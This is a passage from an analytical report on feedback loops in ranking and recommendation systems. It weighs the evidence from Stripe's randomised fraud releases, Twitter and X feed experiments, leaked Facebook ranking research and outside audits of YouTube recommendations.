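Stripe could also use the estimate to work out how much fraud the filter caught. If another 1,000 fraudulent payments had low scores and went through normally, the filter caught about 8,000 of 9,000, or 89%. (These are Manapat's invented numbers, divided by ten.) When Stripe trained a new model, it gave the released payments the same weights, so each counted 20 times. The training data then resembled, on average, what the company would have seen if it had blocked nothing. The correction Ensign and colleagues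 proposed for patrol data uses the same principle, giving less weight to crimes in places where officers were more likely to be.

Releasing 5% of payments regardless of score is wasteful, because a payment with the highest score is almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat's improved version releases many payments just above the cut-off, where the model's predictions are least certain, and very few at the top. In his example, a risk team has a budget of $10,000 a month for deliberate fraud losses and wants to learn as much as possible from it. The company has to record each payment's score and its probability of release, and can then use the same records to test any number of new models or cut-offs.

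The drawback is that rare releases get very large weights. If the filter releases one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments, each one released counts as 10,000 payments. Stripe calculated its accuracy over a moving 90-day window, and the first results jumped as single payments entered or left the window. Weighting also can't account for payments that have no chance of release, because none of them ever appear in the sample.

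The calculation also assumes that the payments are independent. A criminal whose payment is refused may try the same card ten times, and the result of releasing one of those attempts is weak evidence of what would have happened if the first had gone through. Manapat advises releasing or blocking the whole checkout session.

Stripe's *How we built it*, a later article by one of its engineers, reports that the filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments and that roughly one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. If the fraud rate includes the fraud that Stripe blocks, the filter blocks about as many legitimate payments as there are fraudulent ones, so at most about half of its blocks are correct. The article doesn't explain how Stripe counts wrongful blocks, and it is unclear whether the company still releases payments at random.

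Insurers find out whether a claim is fraudulent only if they investigate it, so they miss fraud that looks innocent. According to *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), an insurer that investigates only the most suspicious claims can learn the wrong signs of fraud. The paper recommends picking claims to investigate at random, with each claim's chance proportional to its predicted probability of fraud.

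### Twitter's control group

On a social network, the holdout usually consists of people rather than single decisions. When Twitter began ranking posts on its home timeline with machine learning in 2016, it left a random 1% of users with the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compared this control group, which included almost two million daily active accounts, with a random 4% of the remaining users. Most of the researchers worked at Twitter at the time, and another, Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote *Performative Prediction*, was a paid consultant there.

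They measured how much further posts travelled on the ranked feed. If $r_1$ is the share of people with the ranked feed who saw at least one of a party's posts, and $r_0$ is the share in the control group, the amplification is

$$a = \frac{r_1}{r_0} - 1.$$

For example, if 3% of people with the ranked feed and 2% of the control group see a party's posts, the amplification is 50%.

Between April and August 2020, ranking amplified the posts of all the major parties in the seven countries Huszár and colleagues studied. In every country except Germany, it amplified the main right-wing party significantly more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. The researchers found no significant relation between party and amplification for individual politicians. Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right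 parties less than moderate ones.

This is strong evidence that the ranking changed what people saw, because people were assigned to feeds at random. Twitter explained in a blog post about the study that what people see depends partly on how they interact with the system, so their behaviour did affect the ranking. But Huszár and colleagues measured only who saw the posts, not whether seeing them changed what people liked, shared or followed, so the study doesn't show a loop.

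An outside study, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, went slightly further by asking readers how posts made them feel. The posts favoured by Twitter's ranking expressed more anger than those in a chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and left readers with a worse opinion of their political opponents (by 0.17). Readers' feelings can affect the ranking only if they act on them, so the study still did not show a complete feedback loop.

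Huszár and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses of the control group. Its members follow people who use the ranked feed, and those people share posts that the ranking has shown them. The ranking therefore partly influences what the control group sees, which probably makes the measured differences too small. Twitter also used differences between the two groups to improve its ranking, so the experiment's results fed back into the algorithm it was measuring.

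Researchers could probably have learned more from the control group. By 2020 its members had gone four years without ranking. Comparing the accounts they followed with those followed by other users would have tested whether ranking changes people's networks, with a far larger sample than any outsider could recruit. Huszár and colleagues don't report this comparison. They published their results on political posts in October 2021, about five years after Twitter set up the group.

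### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) examined whom people follow. By the summer of 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so outsiders could run an experiment without the company's help. The researchers recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov and paid them to use one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 participants finished the study. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

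Before the experiment, 76% of the participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. The study therefore tested both the effect of switching the algorithm on for people who had not been using it and the effect of switching it off for people who had.

Switching on the algorithmic feed changed whom people followed. Among participants who had started with the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who moved to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not move. The number of liberal accounts and news outlets people followed did not change significantly. A likely reason for the difference in conservative follows is that the algorithm showed more posts from political activists, and posts with a conservative slant were about 20% more common than in the chronological feed.

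These new follows changed what people saw. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both of their feeds, including the one they weren't using. For people who had switched to the algorithm, the *chronological* feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than for people who had never switched. The algorithm doesn't choose the posts in that feed, so the difference had to come from the accounts people followed.

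This experiment comes closer to showing a complete loop than Twitter's own study did. Because users were randomly assigned, it shows that the algorithm's output changed which accounts they followed. To complete the loop, those new follows must also have led the algorithm to recommend more conservative posts. They very likely did, because the algorithmic feed includes posts from followed accounts. But the experiment didn't separate that effect from the algorithm's general tendency to promote such posts, and it didn't run long enough to show whether the effect kept growing.

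Only about 560 of the people who had started with the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed, so the gap between 11.7% and 8.0% amounts to about ten people. The 60% figure also has a wide margin of error, because the underlying increase of 9 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 15.5. The direction of the effect is fairly convincing, since several related measures moved the same way, but its size could easily be quite different.

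Switching the algorithm off did not undo this. People who moved from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one followed much the same accounts as people who stayed on it. Switching the algorithm on also made people somewhat more conservative about policy priorities, the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine, but switching it off had no significant effect on these views. Neither change affected which party people identified with.

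Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people keep following the accounts the algorithm introduced them to, so its influence lasts after it is switched off. This is plausible, but no participant had the algorithm switched on and then off again. The two results come from different people, who had chosen their original feeds themselves. Those on the chronological feed were older, better educated and more likely to use X for serious news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers accept that something they didn't measure, such as a stronger wish for control, could have affected both the choice of feed and the reaction to a new one.

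The experiment ended in September 2023, about seven years after Twitter introduced the ranked feed, and the paper appeared in *Nature* in February 2026.

### Costs and blind spots

A holdout costs money because some decisions are deliberately worse than they could be, though the cost can be small. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection with populations of a million borrowers, making 8% of decisions at random for nine months lowered the average decision's score, measured in dollars, by about 0.5%. That figure excludes any effect on the cash the collector would finally recover.

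These experiments can also harm borrowers and businesses. About 1,300 of Monedo's random borrowers fell at least three months behind, some 530 more than if their loans had gone bad at the usual rate. Those missed payments may also have damaged their credit records. A random approval helps applicants who can repay but may seriously harm those who can't. A lender could reduce the harm by making random approvals rarer the further applicants fall below the cut-off, as in Manapat's scheme for payments, but it would learn less about the people it rates lowest. With card fraud, the business that made the sale normally loses the money when the cardholder disputes the payment. A payment company that releases suspected fraud as an experiment should therefore cover the losses of the businesses it serves.

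Consent is easier to get on a social network than in lending. A lender can hardly ask applicants to volunteer for random approval, because people who expect a refusal would be the most eager to sign up. Gauthier and colleagues asked their participants for permission, paid them up to $10 and used only settings that X already offered to everyone. But volunteers who answer surveys may differ from other users, and about one in five dropped out before the end. Twitter avoided both problems by drawing its control group from all its users, and it could maintain the group for years.

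Even a large, well-run holdout measures only what it was designed to measure. Monedo's random loans show whether rejected applicants would have repaid, but not how rejection affects applicants. To measure that, the lender would have to follow the later credit records of both those who got random loans and those who were rejected. Stripe's releases show how many blocked payments were honest, but not how much fraud criminals would attempt without a filter, because the releases include only payments attempted while the filter was in place.

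Twitter's control group also can't be used to detect effects that reach all users at once. If politicians learn that angry posts do well on the ranked feed and start writing more of them, the control group sees the angrier posts too, so comparing the groups doesn't reveal the change. The Los Angeles patrol trial had the same flaw, since both of its maps used a shared crime record. Detecting this kind of loop would require holding out whole countries or communities whose members mostly read each other's posts.

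The choice of comparison matters as much as the number of participants. A large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. The X experiment also found no detectable effect on them when it switched the algorithm off. If Gauthier and colleagues had run only that half of the experiment, which had 3,759 participants, they would have found no sign that the algorithm changes whom people follow.

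## Internal research at Facebook

Employees of Facebook (now Meta) studied how its algorithms affected people, using logs that no outsider had, but many of their findings reached the public only through leaks. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020), a Wall Street Journal article, described several internal presentations. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former member of the company's Civic Integrity team, disclosed more than 1,300 documents, many of which Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues later published in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*.

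The documents include measurements from logs, staff opinions, and complaints from publishers and political parties. News reports often treated them alike, although they are very different kinds of evidence.

### Recommendations to join extremist groups

In a 2016 presentation, Monica Lee, a sociologist and researcher at Facebook, reported that extremist content was thriving in more than a third of large German political groups on Facebook. Most of the groups were private or secret, so an outsider could not have done the same study.

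According to Lee's presentation, 64% of all joins to extremist groups came from Facebook's recommendation tools, mainly the "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover" features. The presentation was about German groups, so the figure may not hold elsewhere, though other employees told Horwitz and Seetharaman that the problem wasn't unique to Germany. Horwitz and Seetharaman don't say how many joins the figure covers or how Lee decided which groups were extremist.

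The 64% measures how people arrived, which isn't quite the same as the effect of the recommendations. Of every 100 joins, 64 came through a recommendation. If none of those people would otherwise have joined, the recommendations raised the number of joins from 36 to 100. If half of them would have found a group anyway, the rise was from 68 to 100, or about 47%. A holdout of users who got no group recommendations would have shown which estimate was closer.

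Even the lower figure would be a large effect, and Lee concluded that the recommendation systems "grow the problem". This is good evidence that the recommendations changed what people did. The rest of the loop is likely but was not measured. Most recommendation algorithms use data on what similar users have done, so if this one did too, each new member would have made the group more likely to be recommended to similar people.

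In July 2019 another Facebook researcher set up a dummy account called Carol to study how recommendations respond to behaviour, and engaged with whatever Facebook suggested. Within days Facebook was showing the account only conspiracy theories, lies and graphic content, according to CBS News' *Facebook internal documents show execs knew platform spread misinformation*. Facebook replied that this was a study of a hypothetical user, as The Markup's *Inside The Facebook Papers* (2021) reports. That is a fair point, because the researcher followed the suggestions by design.

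Facebook declined to tell Horwitz and Seetharaman what it had done about Lee's findings. Around the 2020 American election it promised to stop recommending political groups. But The Markup's *Facebook Said It Would Stop Pushing Users to Join Partisan Political Groups* (2021) found 12 political groups among the 100 groups that Facebook recommended most often to a panel of more than 1,900 users in December 2020. An internal investigation the next month confirmed that Facebook had failed to keep its promise, according to The Markup's *Leaked Facebook Documents Reveal How Company Failed on Election Promise* (2021). In the autumn of 2021 Facebook's vice-president Nick Clegg told staff in a memo, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, that the company had permanently stopped recommending civic, political and new groups.

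### The 2018 ranking change

The leaked documents contain much more about the News Feed, the personalised stream of posts where people spend most of their time on Facebook. During 2017 people commented, liked and reshared less and less. In January 2018 the company began to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said research had shown that interacting with friends was better for people than passively watching videos. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that, according to internal memos, the fall in engagement was also a reason for the change.

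Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes an internal note from December 2017 that listed the points Facebook gave each type of interaction. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text 5, and a reply to an event invitation 15. A "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30, and five different words were enough to make it significant. Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the two people were, multiplying by 0.5 if they only shared a group and by 0.3 if they were strangers, so a stranger's comment with five different words still earned 9 points.

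The feed has to rank a post before the user reacts to it, so it uses predictions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, pieces the method together from public descriptions and the leaked documents. In simplified form, the score of a post for a given user is

$$\text{score} = a\sum_k w_k\,p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability that the user will respond in way $k$, $w_k$ is the number of points for that response, and $a$ reflects how close the user is to whoever posted it. Machine learning supplies the probabilities, while employees set the points by hand.

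Suppose two equally close friends each share something, so that $a = 1$ for both. The probabilities here are invented:

| Post | Like (1 point) | Emoji reaction (5 points) | Significant comment (30 points) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holiday photo | 20% | 4% | 1% | 0.70 |
| News story about immigration | 5% | 5% | 4% | 1.50 |

The user is much more likely to respond to the photo, but the news story scores more than twice as high because of a small difference in the chance of a comment. The story also gets the full benefit of the friendship, although a news organisation wrote it. This may be why a change meant to favour friends over publishers could still help publishers whose stories people argued about.

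Facebook chose the points partly by surveying more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they valued. It also used experiments that gave some people's posts a few extra likes or comments, and estimated from the results how many more posts people would write. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, report the company's finding that responses from friends led people to post more. So Facebook wanted a self-reinforcing loop, in which comments would lead to more posts, which would draw more comments.

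The loop Facebook didn't want involved people who post for a living. If a publisher rewrites the headline of the immigration story and the chance of a comment rises from 4% to 6%, the story's score rises from 1.5 to 2.1. More people see the story, and the publisher notices and writes similar headlines, which competitors copy. The logs then contain more comments on such posts, and the software, which learns from the logs, predicts still more, even if no one changes the points.

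### The angry emoji

Much of the coverage in 2021 concerned the five points Facebook gave an angry reaction. But Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* pointed out that "love", "haha", "wow" and "sad" also received five points, so Facebook had not singled out anger.

Angry reactions were also a small part of the total, so they can't have mattered much for most posts. Merrill and Oremus cite a 2020 document that lists 429 million angry reactions a week, compared with 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. At five points per emoji reaction and one per like, the weekly totals would have been about 2 billion points for angry reactions, 55 billion for love and 63 billion for likes.

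It mattered more for particular kinds of post. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political and health misinformation, low-quality news and toxic posts. This finding is fairly solid because it comes from logged data, but it shows only which posts drew the reactions. Those posts probably drew many comments too, and a comment could earn six times as many points as an angry reaction.

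### What publishers and parties told Facebook

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things white people are "guilty of saying", which got 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. He said his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform".

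BuzzFeed had a stake in the matter because its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year, but Facebook's researchers checked and found in November 2018 that BuzzFeed stories with more negative comments got more clicks. The same was true of 13 other publishers and sites. The Washington Post's *‘Definitely not the results we want’* (2021) describes the finding slightly differently, as a link between negative comments and how widely the algorithm promoted a story.

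Both accounts describe a correlation between clicks and unhappy comments. News of a scandal or a disaster attracts both under any ranking. Neither account compares the pattern with the one before January 2018, and without that comparison it can't be attributed to the new formula. The memo's warning that some publishers would exploit the incentive was a prediction by its author.

Political parties said they had already changed what they posted. In an April 2019 report on a research trip to Europe, Facebook employees wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated the new algorithm had shifted its posts from 50% to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks got the most engagement. These are first-hand accounts of how ranking affected what parties posted, but the parties may have blamed the algorithm to excuse their own negativity.

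Outside data only partly support these claims. A Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021) includes an analysis of Polish parties' official pages by Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender. After 2018, negative posts were more likely to get many shares, which fits the complaint. But the opposition party Civic Platform had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost power, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. The internal report didn't name the party that claimed the shift to 80%, so Batorski couldn't check that claim directly.

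Hagey and Horwitz cite a firm's finding that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics and social issues in Spain rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. The clashes are an obvious alternative explanation for the increase.

Broader evidence on what American pages posted comes from *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026), which used posts from a sample of the public pages and groups that 1,115 users followed. In the first year after the ranking change, the political share of posts was 15.5% higher than earlier trends predicted (for example, about 21% instead of 18%), and by the fourth year it was 22.1% higher. The number of political posts barely changed, so total posts must have been roughly 13% lower than expected in the first year.

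Zaman and colleagues interpret this as Facebook filtering out non-political posts, but their data record what pages posted, not what the feed showed. It seems more likely that pages about pets or cooking lost their audience and posted less. That would also be a response to the ranking, but unlike BuzzFeed, these pages would have given up instead of becoming more provocative. Zaman and colleagues also warn that elections, the pandemic and other changes at Facebook overlap with the period, and they treat the result only as an indication of direction.

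Each step of the loop is plausible, but the evidence that publishers and parties became more provocative because of the ranking comes mostly from their own accounts. A 2018 internal slide warned that, if left unchecked, the algorithms would give users "more and more divisive content". No published study has measured whether this happened over several rounds of the loop.

The directory that Cameron and colleagues compiled includes a document titled "Surveying The 2018 Relevance Ranking Holdout", so Facebook apparently kept some users off the new ranking. This may not have helped the company detect a feedback loop, because those users, like Twitter's control group, would still have seen any change in what publishers wrote.

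Comparing countries might have worked better. By the end of September 2018, Facebook was using a mix of MSI and recommended video in 11 countries, and researchers could have checked whether parties there turned negative more slowly than elsewhere. Facebook chose those countries based on how people there used the product, so the comparison would have been imperfect.

### Fixes

Some employees wanted to reduce the most active users' influence on the algorithm. Someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts influenced the ranking far more than someone who responded to 15, and Facebook found that its most active users were much more partisan than average. In 2017 Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led the News Feed integrity team, proposed reducing the spread of posts that these users disproportionately favoured. Joel Kaplan, the company's policy chief, worried about the effect on publishers with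 enthusiastic followings. Zuckerberg approved the change but cut its strength by 80%, according to people briefed on the meeting.

Other proposals concerned reshares. One part of the 2018 formula, "downstream MSI", raised a post's rank if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would respond to it. Tests showed that weakening this part for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending it. In an April 2020 memo, she wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the extension but wouldn't launch it if it reduced engagement much. In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

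Facebook also had a tool for demoting harmful posts, which typically halved a post's score. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. Most posts scored in the hundreds, but a few scored as much as a billion, so a harmful post with such a score could stay at the top of the feed even after it was demoted.

Facebook cut every emoji reaction from five points to four in 2018. It rejected several proposals to treat anger differently, then cut all the reactions to one and a half points in 2020. Around the end of September 2020, it reduced the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same.

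That is the clearest published evidence that the points affected what people saw, and it suggests that at least this fix did the company little harm. But Facebook made other changes at about the same time, such as no longer counting single-character comments, which people had used to push posts up the feed. The change to the angry emoji may therefore not explain all of the improvement. The improvement also doesn't show whether publishers changed what they wrote.

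### Facebook's replies

Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, rejected the claim that Facebook ignored inconvenient research. He accused the newspaper of picking quotations from individual documents and presenting complicated questions as if they had one right answer. He argued that some fixes researchers suggest have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits, so rejecting a proposal doesn't prove indifference. He added that it would be more worrying if the company didn't do such research.

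He has a point about selection. Haugen came from a team whose job was to look for harm, and her documents may leave out studies that found none. Several of the findings are known mainly from a sentence or two in a news article. But the documents do include favourable results. A November 2019 note describes MSI as "beneficial for most metrics" during 2018, and according to another memo, users found posts from close connections more meaningful.

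A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because the ranking had already counted likes, comments and shares. She also said that the company had run three tests before the launch. Those tests could show how users reacted to the new feed in the short run, but could show little about how publishers would adapt to it over the following year. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the integrity team existed to deal with this.

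In his memo to staff, Clegg argues that Facebook is not the main cause of polarisation, which began rising in the United States decades before social media and has fallen in some countries where many people use it. The 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no effect on political attitudes supports him, as do two others from the same project, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. This is a good answer to the charge that Facebook divided America, but it does not rule out a feedback loop, which needs only publishers who post what the ranking rewards. Clegg also concedes that the change made people more likely to see posts from relatives and old classmates with extreme views.

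### Detection and publication

| Finding | Evidence | First use | First internal evidence | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendations led to most joins to extremist groups | Lee's data on how people joined | By 2016 | 2016 | May 2020 |
| Stories with negative comments got more clicks | Researchers' analysis of comments and clicks | January 2018 | November 2018 | October 2021 |
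| Parties said they had turned negative | Employees' conversations with parties | January 2018 | April 2019 | September 2021 |
| Angry reactions were more common on harmful posts | Data scientists' reaction counts | 2017 | 2019 | October 2021 |

If the November memo counts as the first evidence of a loop, the 2018 ranking change had a detection delay of about ten months and a publication delay of nearly three years. If the parties' accounts count instead, the delays were 15 months and about two and a half years. Lee's finding took roughly four years to become public, and its detection delay is unknown without the date the recommendations began.

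In late 2018 Facebook publicly acknowledged that its algorithm rewarded sensational "borderline" posts, according to The Conversation's *Facebook algorithm changes suppressed journalism and meddled with democracy*. But it did not disclose the sizes of the effects or the points the algorithm gave to reactions. In 2017 it had told a news site that emoji reactions counted "a little more than likes", when they counted five times as much.

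Facebook found a different problem with the ranking change much sooner. By April 2018, three months after the launch, it knew that MSI was reducing the number of daily users of its Android app in India. By the end of September, it had adjusted the ranking in 11 countries. The company routinely tracked daily users everywhere, but its researchers seem to have looked into negative comments only after Peretti complained.

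## Outside audits of recommendation systems

Outside researchers can't look up how people joined a group, as Facebook's own researchers could, so they write programs that follow a platform's recommendations, collect public comments or record what volunteers do in their browsers. Much of this work concerns YouTube, because many people feared that its recommendations led viewers to steadily more extreme videos, an effect known as the "rabbit hole".

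The suspected feedback loop could run within a single account or across many users. In a single account, someone watches a political video, YouTube recommends similar ones, and whatever the person watches next affects later recommendations. This can happen without retraining the software. If many viewers of one video go on to watch another, software retrained on everyone's records may also recommend the second video to people who would never have looked for it.

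It is easy to show that viewing affects recommendations. In January 2019 YouTube wrote that viewers had complained of "endless cookie videos" after watching a single recipe. It is much harder to show that recommendations change what people watch. YouTube says that they drive 70% of views, according to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, but that figure doesn't show what people would have watched otherwise. Someone who already likes far-right videos will be recommended more of them and click, and their viewing record will look just like that of someone who came to like such videos through recommendations. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to know what each person would have watched without the recommendations.

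### Crawling the recommendations

Guillaume Chaslot, a programmer who had worked on recommendations at YouTube in 2011, began tracking them from outside in 2016. MIT Technology Review (2018) describes how his software opened a video and then repeatedly clicked on "Up next". For search phrases such as "vaccines facts" and "global warming", it ended up at conspiracy theories and anti-science videos. The Markup's *Investigating YouTube's Ideological "Rabbit Hole"* (2022) reports that he published an analysis a few weeks after the 2016 American election, claiming that YouTube had pushed more pro-Trump than pro-Clinton videos.

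YouTube replied in 2018 that the system had "changed substantially" since Chaslot worked there and now took account of viewers' satisfaction as well as watch time. This doesn't answer his findings, which came from crawls he made after he left. A better objection is that he chose the search terms himself and his program clicked on whatever came up, which people don't do. Chaslot also pointed out that outsiders can't tell whether a video with 2.5 million views was recommended 50 million times or only 500,000 times.

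For *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) collected recommendations every day from October 2018 to February 2020. They took the first 20 shown next to the latest video from each of more than 1,000 American news and information channels. They then used a text classifier to estimate which of the eight million recommendations led to conspiracy videos. In a test, 78% of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial, and it flagged 86% of the conspiracy videos. The estimated share of such recommendations peaked at almost 10% at the end of 2018 and fell to 3% by early June 2019.

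In between, YouTube had changed the system. In January 2019 it announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos containing harmful falsehoods. In June, Google's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019) reported that US views of such videos from recommendations had dropped by more than half. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* later reported a 70% drop in watch time by early autumn, counting only recommendations from channels the viewer didn't subscribe to.

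Faddoul and colleagues found a smaller drop in the share of conspiracy videos when they gave more weight to recommendations that appeared next to popular videos. By that measure, the share had been rising again since May 2019, and by early 2020 it was only 40% lower than at the January 2019 announcement.

YouTube's figures are weak evidence that recommendations affect viewing. Views through recommendations are almost bound to fall when there are fewer recommendations. The figures leave out people who found the same videos through searches, subscriptions or other websites, so they don't show how much total viewing fell.

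Faddoul and colleagues suspected a loop in which conspiracy videos hold people's attention, so the software recommends more of them, and people watch more. Their crawler couldn't test this because it had no viewing history and no person was watching the videos. Such a loop could have caused the peak in late 2018, but so could a surge in uploads or a change by YouTube's engineers.

### Videos of children

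In *The implications of venturing down the rabbit hole*, Kaiser and Rauchfleisch (2019) describe how they and Yasodara Córdova set out to map Brazilian YouTube. They started with 1,851 channels and followed YouTube's channel recommendations for five steps, which gave them 12,341 channels. They looked closely at about 3,000, and around 50 of those led them to a cluster of videos of lightly dressed children, a discovery they call "pure luck".

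Many of the videos were innocent home movies, but YouTube was recommending them to people who had been watching sexual content. A mother near Rio de Janeiro told the New York Times that a video of her 10-year-old daughter playing in a pool had reached 400,000 views.

Of the outside findings about YouTube, this is the strongest sign of a feedback loop operating through all users' viewing records. The families had not presented their videos as sexual, so the software probably connected the videos because the same people had watched them. Recommending them together would have brought in more such viewers, whose viewing would have strengthened the connection. But the researchers couldn't see who had watched the videos or how those viewers had found them. Journalists had reported in February 2019 that predators were using YouTube comments to guide one another to videos of children, which could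 also explain some of the views.

YouTube denied there was a rabbit hole effect. After the newspaper contacted the company, the system stopped linking some of the videos, which YouTube attributed to routine adjustments. It said it would limit recommendations of videos that put children at risk, but it refused to stop recommending all videos of children because their creators relied on the traffic. The study can no longer be repeated because YouTube also removed the channel recommendations the researchers had used, saying that few people clicked on them.

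The newspaper published the findings on 3 June 2019. Kaiser and Rauchfleisch had gone to journalists because they expected a scientific journal to take at least a year. Nobody has established when YouTube began to group the videos, so the time it took to detect the grouping is unknown.

### Tracking commenters and viewers

Crawls show what YouTube recommends, but not what people do. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) used public comments to follow real people over several years. They collected more than 72 million comments from 349 channels. They sorted the channels into ordinary media and three political groups: the "Intellectual Dark Web" (academics and podcasters who discuss controversial subjects), the "Alt-lite" (right-wing activists who reject white supremacy) and the "Alt-right" (channels close to white supremacy).

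The researchers looked at people who had commented only on the two milder groups' videos in 2017. Of those they could still track, about 12% commented on an Alt-right video in 2018, compared with around 5% of people who had commented only on media channels. About 40% of the Alt-right's commenters in 2018 had started out in the milder groups.

This is good evidence that people moved, but weak evidence that recommendations were the cause. Someone whose views were hardening for other reasons would show the same pattern of comments. Alt-right channels also published little before 2016, so earlier viewers had few such videos to comment on.

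Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected over two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated people clicking through them at random. About 4% of simulated users who started from an Alt-lite channel reached an Alt-right channel within five clicks on channel recommendations, a feature that YouTube said few people used. With video recommendations, only about 0.05% did. The recommendations date from after the comments and YouTube's January changes, and were not based on viewing history.

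*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) measured viewing directly, using the research company Nielsen's records of the websites that 309,813 Americans visited on desktop computers from 2016 to 2019. People reached 36% of far-right videos from another YouTube video and 8% from the homepage. Both places show recommendations, so recommendations could have led to at most about 44% of the views (slightly more if people had several browser tabs open). The same sum is 41% for centrist videos and 51% for left-leaning ones, so far-right videos didn't depend unusually heavily on recommendations.

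Far-right videos on YouTube were no more common late in a viewing session than early in it, which is evidence against a feedback loop that acts within a session. A slower loop is harder to rule out, because the far right's share of all viewing time rose from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019, while the number of people who mainly watched far-right channels stayed small. A loop that kept committed viewers watching longer would produce this pattern, but so would a growing interest in politics. People who mainly watched far-right channels also visited far-right websites more than others did, which suggests that YouTube wasn't the only source of their interest.

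The panel's main weakness is that it doesn't record recommendations that people ignored. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, solved this with a browser extension that saved the recommendations on each video page. They recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans, who had also answered surveys, from July to December 2020. They looked for cases where someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without subscribing to any channel of that type. The types included "alternative" channels, which try to make discredited views respectable, and "extremist" channels, such as those of white supremacists.

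| Conditions, added one at a time | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The channel was of a more extreme type than the last one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person didn't subscribe to the channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person didn't subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

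People rarely stumbled into extreme channels through recommendations in 2020. Subscribers accounted for most of the viewing of these channels, and people who had scored high on hostility to women in a 2018 survey watched them far more than other people did.

These results are weaker evidence about a feedback loop than about how people enter one. If a person follows a recommendation in August, subscribes to the channel and follows 50 more recommendations by December, Chen and colleagues' strictest definition counts only the first click, although a loop would operate through the other 50. The 2018 survey came before the viewing that Chen and colleagues recorded, but respondents may already have been using YouTube. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the people most open to such videos may have been drawn in before the 2019 changes.

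### Bots that copy real viewers

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues combined a panel with bots. They chose 125 viewing histories from a newer Nielsen panel, most of them from heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three picked only from the recommendations. One picked the top video in the sidebar, another a random video from the sidebar, and the third a random video from the homepage.

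On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person had. The difference was small for people with centrist tastes and largest for those who watched the most far-right content. In the earlier panel, people who watched several far-right videos in quick succession watched more of them afterwards. Bots that started with the same histories and then followed the recommendations did not match this increase, so people's own choices probably explain it better than the algorithm does.

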